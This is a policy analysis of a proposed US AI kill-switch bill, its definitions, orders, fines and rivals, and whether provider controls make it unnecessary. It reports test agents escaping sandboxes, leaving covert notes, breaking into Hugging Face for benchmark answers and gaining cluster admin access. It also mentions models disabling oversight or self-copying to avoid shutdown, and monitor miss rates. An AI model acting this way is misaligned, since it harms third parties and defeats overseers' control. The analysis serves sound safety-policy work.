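The summary from Lieu's office lists throttling among the abilities that companies would have to maintain. The text only requires CISA to consider mandating throttling, so CISA could decide that the four basic abilities were enough.

A provider could not carry out the last measure alone. It can keep an earlier version of its model ready, but a hospital that uses the model has to connect its own software to the backup and check that the results are safe. The bill imposes no duty on the hospital. CISA would have to consider the risk of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure, so it might ask providers for plans covering such customers.

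CISA would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down. These are due 180 days after the bill becomes law, but the compulsory rule is due after 90, so companies could have to follow the rule for three months before the standards are published.

### Covered incidents

A *covered incident* triggers the duty to report and the secretary's power to issue an order. Four kinds of event count as covered incidents if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". *Red-teaming* means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

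The most straightforward kind is serious harm, where the model does something that its developer or operator did not intend and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million. Harrow's wrong doses would qualify if they killed ten people and Harrow were large enough for the bill to apply. The second kind is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a model down, which seems to include sabotage by an employee as well as by the model. The third is a model hiding a capability, an intention or an action from the systems that monitor it or can shut it down.

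The last kind is a *loss-of-control scenario*, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives serious examples, including a model that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without permission. But the definition does not require any harm, so an agent that deleted a customer's test files to make a task look finished might meet it. If a provider's agents carried out ten million tasks a day and one in a million pursued an unintended goal, the provider would have to report ten incidents a day. CISA would almost certainly need to narrow the definition.

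The company would have to report each incident within 15 days of learning of it, so the secretary could not rely on these reports to learn of a fast-moving attack in time. The reports would still help CISA see patterns across companies.

The exception for testing matters because the attack on Hugging Face, which Lieu's office cites as a reason for the bill, began in an OpenAI test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would apply to the attack. That depends on when a test ends. One could argue that the exception stopped applying once the agent left the controlled environment and entered another company's systems. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a test.

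Lieu's office also presents the bill as an answer to the trouble over Fable 5, but the secretary probably could not have used it to issue Lutnick's order. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing the model. No one had died, and the model was not pursuing a goal of its own. The bill would not change export-control law, so the Commerce Department could still send another letter.

### The order and the appeal

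The secretary of homeland security could order the company to act once a covered incident "has occurred", but not on the basis of risk alone. The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, described the power as applying when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill uses "credible risk" only in the part about graduated measures.

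Waiting for an incident makes sense if the danger grows gradually, as it does when agents begin to disobey. It would be of little use against a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because the first covered incident might be an outbreak.

The action ordered must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. If one customer's agents had gone wrong, an order to suspend that customer would be much easier to defend than an order to shut the model down for everyone. But the test does not cover harm that the order itself might do. An order could halt Harrow's model even if the clinics' doctors would make more mistakes without it. The secretary could consider this harm, and a court might insist on it, but it is not in the clause on orders.

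The company would then have to do three things as soon as practicable. It must preserve the model's weights and *telemetry*, the records of what the system did, so that investigators can work out what happened. It must tell operators and users about the order as far as it can. For the homework app, this would probably mean telling the app company and leaving it to tell the pupils. It must also confirm to the secretary that it has carried out the order. The department must check that it has, by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or another forensic method.

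The provider would carry out the shutdown itself. The bill gives officials no password, remote command or place in the provider's control room. If the provider refused, the secretary's main options would be to fine it or ask the attorney general to take it to court, and the model could keep running in the meantime.

A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout, so a company could have to keep its model off for up to a week before its request was decided. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

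This is much more than Anthropic had in June, when the letter gave it no route of appeal. But only the company subject to the order could use the procedure. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the loss of Fable 5, would need another legal basis for its challenge. The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting one, so the company might have to negotiate an end to the order, as Anthropic did.

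The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, including the finding that led to it. The public might see less, because nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

### Fines and undiscovered faults

The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for violating the bill, and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency-order rules. The company would get notice and a chance to be heard before any fine. At the $20 million maximum, fines on a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would equal a year's revenue after 25 days. If Anthropic had defied an order like June's for all 18 days, it could have owed $360 million.

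The higher fine would apply if the company failed to do anything required of it after an order, so a provider that shut its model down at once but deleted the telemetry would risk it too. When setting the amount, the secretary would have to consider the seriousness of the violation, the company's history, and whether it had tried to comply and reported the problem itself.

Under the bill, a company would not be liable for a minor violation or a technical defect if it fixed the problem within 30 days of discovering it. Suppose Harrow were large enough for the bill to apply. If its engineers repaired the stop command within 30 days of finding it broken in July, the bill would treat Harrow as never having been in violation, even though the model kept recommending wrong doses after the company decided to stop it.

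The 30 days begin only on discovery, and the bill requires no drills, scheduled tests or regular inspections. The department could investigate a company and demand documents or testimony, but the only check it must carry out comes after an order, when a broken command would already have caused harm. CISA might be able to require regular tests in its rule. Without them, whether companies stay ready would depend largely on their own diligence.

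### Existing controls and new duties

| What the bill would require | What providers can already do | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | Withdraw a model from the servers they control | A duty to keep the ability working at all times |
| Terminate users' access | Disable keys and close accounts | The same duty |
| Suspend an account, user or use pattern | Ban accounts, block individual users, filter requests | The secretary may also identify the target |
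| Shut the technology down | Take a model off their servers or cut the power | A duty to stay ready |
| Throttle, restrict or replace a model, if CISA requires it | Rate limits, feature switches and rollbacks | A possible legal duty to have these ready |
| Report covered incidents | Disclose them voluntarily or under other laws | A federal deadline of 15 days |
| Obey an emergency order | Act on their own judgement, or on an order under another law | A named official, stated grounds and a proportionality test |
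| Preserve weights and telemetry after an order | Keep both in storage | A duty to keep them for investigators |
| Notify users and confirm that the order has been carried out | Send emails and error messages | A duty to do both |
| Prove that they obeyed | Test themselves or invite outside evaluators | Compulsory verification by the government |
| Pay for violations | Lose customers, or pay penalties under other laws | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million after an order |

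The bill would require few new kinds of control, since large providers already have some version of the first four for models on their own servers. But providers would now have to maintain these controls, and an official could decide when they must use them. The bill would not require a provider to stop a dangerous model on its own initiative. Until an order came, a company that knew of a serious fault would only have to report it, and only if the fault had caused a covered incident.

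The reporting deadline also has some precedent. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

### California's "full shutdown"

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have imposed a similar duty. Before training a very large model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and any modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them. The duty did not cover copies held by others, so a developer could still have published the model's weights.

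TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes SB 1047 as an attempt to legislate "government-accessible kill switches". This is misleading because the developer would have held the switch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing in part that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

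Lieu's bill uses a similar $100 million computing threshold but does not mention training, so it is unclear whether CISA could require a company to be able to stop a model that is still being trained. SB 1047 was stricter on this point. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, has since won a seat in the House, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists independently verified safety standards among his plans there.

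### Other proposals in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler duty in his AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to have a kill switch, and the company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement.

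Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay, so the Senate never voted on the bill. Paul's concern is reasonable if the duty has no clear limits. Lieu's revenue threshold would exclude most medical software companies, though it might not exclude the large model their products run on.

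The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would instead let the secretary of commerce order a company to suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Disobeying an order could lead to civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could act before any incident and against models that a company uses only internally, which Lieu's bill may not allow.

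Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft bill that would apply even earlier. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. It would also require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan relied on a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks, and the senators had published no text by mid-September. Blocking a release is less disruptive than a shutdown, but it cannot address dangers discovered after release.

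### The British amendment

In Britain, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to cause a breach or failure in important computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The campaign group ControlAI helped to develop the amendment.

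The amendment, UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would require more of operators than Lieu's bill would. They would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, set up secure communication with the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. An emergency exercise would probably have exposed Harrow's broken command in June.

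The regulations could also let officials close an operator's premises or turn off its systems themselves if they reasonably believed that the operator was breaking these rules or was about to. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures or order compensation, which Lieu's bill does not offer. The minister would have to explain any shutdown order to Parliament within seven days.

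A data centre's operator can stop any model running on its machines, including a downloaded copy. But the same data centre may also host hospital records and payment systems, so shutting it down entirely could do great damage. Stopping only the AI system would avoid much of this damage if the operator could tell which machines were running it. A British order also would not stop a model that runs in American data centres and serves British users over the internet.

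The Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, and the government rejected it. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), a government spokesperson argued that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere.

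The government proposed its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's aim as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspectors could find that a company's stop command did not work, but inspection powers alone would not let a minister order the company to use one.

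### The status of H.R. 9917

At the start of December 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still a bill. It was introduced on 23 July, according to the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives, and in late November it was with the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the *lame duck* session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. Otherwise, the bill will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it.

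The bill's prospects may be better next year, when Democrats will control both chambers. Broadband Breakfast reports that House Democrats have elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moran will co-chair a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. President Trump could still veto the bill. In September, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

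The bill will also compete with the FRONTIER Act for Congress's time. That act's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it, and Lieu is drafting a second bill, on testing, auditing and disclosure. Congress could combine these proposals into one law, which might include both the requirement in Lieu's first bill to keep a working switch and the FRONTIER Act's power to act before an incident.

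## Do existing controls make a mandate unnecessary?

Providers already have most of the controls that Lieu's bill lists, so Congress may have little to gain by requiring them. The argument that the bill is redundant has four premises:

1. Providers can already do everything the bill would require.
2. They will do it in time, without an order.
3. When they act, they reach every copy of the model that matters.
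4. If a provider refuses, the government can already compel it.

The bill is useful only where a premise is false and the bill would fix the underlying problem. Providers cannot stop a stolen copy of a model, for example, but neither could a law that binds only providers.

### The controls providers have

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing a model while it is in use. Six monitor what the model does, seven verify that the monitoring is accurate, and seven limit the model's behaviour or people's access to it. A method is rated *currently deployable* if a major provider already uses the underlying technology, *near-term* if it is two or three years away, *requires R&D* if it is five to ten years away, and *speculative* if it exists only in academic papers. The evidence comes from company documentation, covering Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in detail and Amazon more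 briefly.

Fifteen of the twenty controls were judged currently deployable, including rate limits and an off-switch. Rate limits were easy to assess because all four companies have them and publish figures. The off-switch was harder because all four have it only in part. Ansari defines it as written procedures for slowing a customer's access after signs of misuse, suspending a customer, retiring a version of a model with notice, and ending the whole service in a catastrophe. The evidence consists mainly of rules for suspending accounts and schedules for retiring models, with nothing on ending the service in a catastrophe. A retirement schedule is close to the opposite of an emergency stop, because it is meant to give customers time to prepare.

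Calling a control "currently deployable" also does not mean that it would work under attack or that an outsider could check it. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty controls, agreed with Ansari on five, and was more cautious by one point on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they did not. With only seven controls, either figure could be far off.

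Ansari then asked whom each control would stop. Thirteen of the twenty controls are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with a state's resources, and none against a state that runs the model itself. Rate limits give partial protection against such a state, because it might need a commercial platform to work on a large scale. The off-switch is inadequate because the state can run the model on its own machines.

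Providers can largely already stop the models they sell. In June, Anthropic took two models offline worldwide the same evening it received the government's letter. But the letter did not require Anthropic to find and stop every copy that its American staff were running. OpenAI faced that harder task in July, after its test agents attacked another company.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling to customers, caused some of it, though the test used a version with weaker safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had left out many of its usual protections to measure the most the models could do.

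Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer with no direct connection to the internet. The agent could install software from an internal store called Artifactory. The agents discovered that they could leave one another notes there, and that flaws in Artifactory let them reach the internet. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes.

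The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They used login details that people had accidentally left public, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories. Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed. They kept going because they had read a public description of the test and wrongly believed that OpenAI's version had a stricter marking scheme.

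| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the notes and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym, and the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes Artifactory offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
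| 8 July | Agents find a new way to leave notes and get online |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and blocks the test entirely |
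| 23 July | By this date, OpenAI believes it has shut down all work involving the research model's family |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another version from that family |

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and begun containing it before hearing from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that software using a language model detected the pattern among the company's security alerts.

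OpenAI began stopping the test on the day of the July alert, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, so even an instant shutdown would have been too late. A better opportunity came on 27 June, when responders had already traced the activity to agents moving through the network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The responders had the authority to recommend a stop but chose not to.

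A stop on 27 June might not have been enough either. OpenAI interrupted its tests in early July, but the agents were back online a day after it resumed them. The leaders handling the outage did not yet know about the notes or understand their significance, although another team had seen them in May. Stopping a model achieves little if the company restarts it before understanding the fault, and Lieu's bill sets no conditions for a restart.

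The version that OpenAI found on 29 July also weakens the premise that providers can stop whatever they run. OpenAI was still finding copies on its own systems ten days after the alert, during a company-wide emergency. OpenAI's technical report describes this version as lightly used, which may be why staff missed it. A legal duty could help if it required providers to keep a current list of every running copy. The bill does not mention such a list, but CISA, which would write the detailed rules, might be able to require one.

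OpenAI thinks better monitoring would have made the most difference. It says its current system, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from this incident, so it should do well on this one and may do less well on an incident that looks different.

Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decision of 27 June and the shutdown after 19 July, which are the events most relevant to whether OpenAI can stop its models in time.

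### Whether the bill would have applied

Lieu's office cites the breach as a reason for the bill, but the bill's exemption for structured testing may apply to it. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concludes that the breach may not qualify for a shutdown order, while HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* says the bill would not cover it at all. HotHardware's claim is probably too strong, since the agents had left their controlled environment.

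The fit is poor because the draft was written before the intrusion was made public. The published draft is dated 13 July, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part in it on 21 July.

A second difficulty is that the bill may not cover the research model, which only a few OpenAI employees used. The text Lieu filed in the U.S. House of Representatives covers a company that makes "such technology" available to a third party. This could mean that a company with one qualifying product must be able to stop all its large models, or only those it offers to others. On the narrower reading, the bill would cover GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model, which did most of the damage.

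If the bill had been in force and had clearly covered both models, the secretary of homeland security could hardly have ordered a shutdown before 20 July, when OpenAI itself learned what its agents had done. By then the test was already stopping. An order might have led OpenAI to shut down the rest of the model family sooner, and the government's compulsory check afterwards might have found the version OpenAI missed.

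The reporting duty could have made more difference than the switch. An agent that reaches the internet against its developer's wishes arguably meets the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario. If OpenAI's 15-day reporting period had started when its team saw this in late May, the company would have had to report to the government by about 10 June, a month before the breach. Writing the report might also have alerted the leaders who did not know. Both effects depend on removing the exemption for tests and on the team recognising that it had to report what it saw.

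### Money, reputation and delay

OpenAI has also stopped models voluntarily. In July it paused an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). After the Hugging Face breach, it paused part of the training of models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and OpenAI described the cost and delay as significant.

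Providers have commercial reasons to avoid a disaster, but stopping a model costs them money immediately, while the disaster may never happen. Suppose a provider earns $10 million a day from a model and finds a fault with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage within a week. The expected damage is $100 million, and a week's shutdown would cost the provider $70 million. If the provider had to pay for all the damage, it would save money by stopping. If it expected to pay for only half, its expected loss would be $50 million, which is less than the cost of a shutdown, so it would have a financial reason to keep selling.

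Reputation can change the result. If the disaster would also cost the provider $3 billion in future business, its expected loss rises to $80 million and stopping is again the cheaper choice. Reputation matters less if the provider thinks nobody will trace the harm to its model, or if customers have no other provider to switch to.

It is hard to predict how much of the damage a provider would pay for. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that responsibility is less clear for AI than for other software, because a court would have to separate the effects of the model, the data and how people managed both. She adds that some states will not let a company blame the AI itself.

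Bhargava also reports that some customers already ask for contract terms that let them stop a supplier's AI. Such terms help a hospital that fears a faulty model on its own systems, but they don't help outsiders whom the model harms. No contract between OpenAI and its customers protected Hugging Face, which would have had no say in whether the test continued.

The provider also has to notice the problem. Axios describes an Anthropic trial, reported with the older Claude Opus 4.6, in which automated monitors faced 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. They caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Newer monitors may do better, but a provider that is willing to shut down its service, and has a mechanism that works perfectly, can still act too late.

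Requiring a provider to keep a shutdown switch would not change its financial calculation, because the provider could still decide when to use it. A government order to use the switch could, because the bill's maximum fine for defying one is $20 million a day, twice what the provider in the example earns in a day. The fine alone might not persuade a company that took in more than $7.3 billion a year from a model, since that is more than $20 million a day. The government would then need a court order or have to rely on the company's fear of a public fight.

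### Copies outside the provider's control

Providers do not control downloaded, customer-held or stolen copies of their models. These copies matter even though the most capable models are hosted, because someone planning an attack only needs a model that is good enough, and open models are not far behind the hosted ones.

Lieu's bill would not fix this. Reaching the other copies would probably require control over hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass it, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

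Such a system could stop a stolen model as easily as a hosted one. It would also give whoever controlled the authorisations power over every program on those chips, far more than the bill would give the secretary of homeland security.

### Existing government powers

The June order shows that the American government can get a model shut down, but export law was a clumsy way to do it. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that the order did not stop an American from questioning Fable 5 and forwarding the answers abroad. The institute also objects that the jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the Commerce Department took no action against.

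Export controls would have suited the Hugging Face breach even less. The danger came from the research model's behaviour, regardless of who ran the test. The department might have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from using the model, but their American colleagues could have continued the test.

A more basic gap is that an order cannot fix a broken stop command like Harrow's. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues for the bill on this ground in the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, saying that no law guarantees that companies can shut down a model that malfunctions or escapes control.

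Steinhauser is right about the gap, which is the best reason for a standing duty. But the bill would only partly fill it unless CISA required regular tests.

### Objections to the bill

Some of the critics' objections to the bill apply more to the emergency order than to the duty to keep a switch. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. Lieu's bill names an official and lists grounds, but the grounds are vague enough that this objection is partly justified.

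A command that can stop a model everywhere would be a valuable target for attackers. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* recalls a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because people feared it would create a single point of failure. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, predicts that a mandated switch would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent.

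That prediction seems too strong for Lieu's bill. Large providers already have commands that stop their models, so intruders already have a target, and the bill would not give the government a copy. But a duty to act quickly might encourage companies to let one employee issue the command alone. Requiring two people would make an intruder's job harder but would also slow a legitimate shutdown.

The model itself may be the attacker. On 19 July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, which might have let them interfere with a shutdown. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who supports the bill, says that models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves elsewhere to avoid a shutdown. If a model might resist a shutdown, the company needs a switch that does not depend on systems the model can reach, and the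 bill does not require one.

**Political misuse.** Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, told Reason that a mandated shutdown switch for a communications technology would be "extraordinarily dangerous" if a government abused it. He also thinks such a switch could violate the constitutional protection of free speech. R Street made a similar complaint about the June order, arguing that officials could now use export controls against any AI company they found inconvenient.

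Lieu replies that the government needs clear authority and a clear process. A law with stated grounds, a report to Congress and a right to go to court is better than a private letter. But the law defines a loss-of-control scenario so broadly that it undermines this protection. If every large provider has several minor incidents a day, a hostile secretary could always find grounds to act against any of them. Narrowing the definition to serious incidents would reduce the paperwork and the opportunity for abuse.

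Foreign governments have a related worry, that the United States could shut off technology they use. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. A law with that name would probably make their job harder. A hospital in France might reasonably prefer a less capable model that no American official could turn off.

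Thierer fears that a mandate would create a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal requirement and stop trying to outdo their competitors. This could happen if companies now compete seriously on their ability to stop a model, but there is little sign that they do, since most of their safety frameworks are vague about when the company would pause.

Mark Beall, who leads the AI Policy Network and supports the bill, expects the opposite effect. He argues that brakes allow cars to go fast, and that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. If Beall is right, companies should want to build good shutdown switches anyway, which weakens the case for a legal duty. A law would then matter mainly for the companies slowest to see the advantage.

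An ordered shutdown would hurt customers who depend on the model, just as a voluntary one does. Lieu's office replies that the graduated framework would let the government match its response to the severity of the incident. That helps when a milder measure is enough, but a customer with no substitute could still lose an essential service.

Hugging Face faced a smaller version of this problem when hosted models' safeguards blocked its staff's requests to analyse the attack because the requests contained real attack code. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A security team that relied on a single hosted model might be unable to respond at all if the government shut that model down during an attack. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a model they can run themselves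 ready before an attack.

**Cost and foreign competition.** Bhargava expects opposition because building these controls is expensive and some existing technology lacks them. But if compliance would be expensive, providers probably lack some of the controls, which weakens the claim that the bill is redundant. Thierer also argues that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage because American law does not govern Chinese systems. The cost of a shutdown switch alone is unlikely to decide that competition, but customers' fear of losing service might affect it.

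Thierer also doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. The Hugging Face timeline supports this view, since the attack ended before any official could have known about it.

In support of a mandate, Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The poll is good evidence that a law would be popular, but it doesn't show whether this one would work.

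### Five cases

The value of a mandate depends heavily on what has gone wrong. The table compares the controls in five situations. The last row covers the duty to keep a switch together with the emergency order in Lieu's bill.

| Control | One malicious user | A campaign across many accounts | A bypass anyone can use | A model that escapes a test | Copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Slows harm that needs many answers | Weak, because each account has its own limit | Weak if one answer is enough | Helps only if the company limits its own tests | No effect |
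| Usage cap | Stops the account until the cap resets | Weak, because each new account brings a new cap | Limits each user, not the total | A budget for each agent could end a long attempt | No effect |
| Account ban | Stops the account, though the person may return | Works until the operator opens replacements | Too many people to ban | No customer account to close | No effect |
| Allowlist | Keeps out users who fail the checks | Makes each new account harder to get | Confines the bypass to approved customers | No effect | No effect |
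| Withdrawal or rollback | Works, but punishes everyone else | Works, but punishes everyone else | Works until the provider has a fix | Works if the company finds every running copy | Leaves the thief's copy running |
| Order under existing American law | Can require the provider to refuse a foreign customer | Possible if the operator is foreign | Used against Fable 5 in June | Poor fit | May stop exports, but not a copy already abroad |
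| Lieu's bill | Adds little to an ordinary ban | Adds little unless the provider refuses to act | Keeps a switch ready; an order must wait for an incident | Could help, but the exemption for tests may exclude it | No effect on the thief's copy |

For a malicious user or a campaign, the hard part is recognising who is behind an account, as it was at Tumbler Ridge. Requiring providers to maintain a shutdown capability would not help with that.

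The bill matters more when anyone can use a bypass, because closing individual accounts will not stop a method that any customer can copy. The provider may have to withdraw the model until it has a fix, but a provider that disagrees about the danger may keep selling, as Anthropic did until Lutnick's letter arrived. The duty to maintain a switch would ensure that Anthropic could comply, but it would not settle whether the government was right about the bypass. The emergency power would probably be unavailable until someone had used the bypass to cause a covered incident.

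New rules could add most in the case of an escaped model, because no customer is watching and the company may be the only one that knows. Useful rules would cover internal tests, require a report of the first escape and name someone who must approve a restart. Lieu's bill contains only the reporting requirement, and it exempts the internal tests that requirement would need to cover.

A much simpler control, a computing budget for each attempt, might also have helped OpenAI. The agents behind the breach used extremely large amounts of computing for reasoning, often on tasks that no model had ever solved. A budget, like the spending caps that providers offer customers, could have ended many of those attempts before the agents turned to other companies' systems. But OpenAI would then have learned less about what its models could do with more time, which the test was meant to measure.
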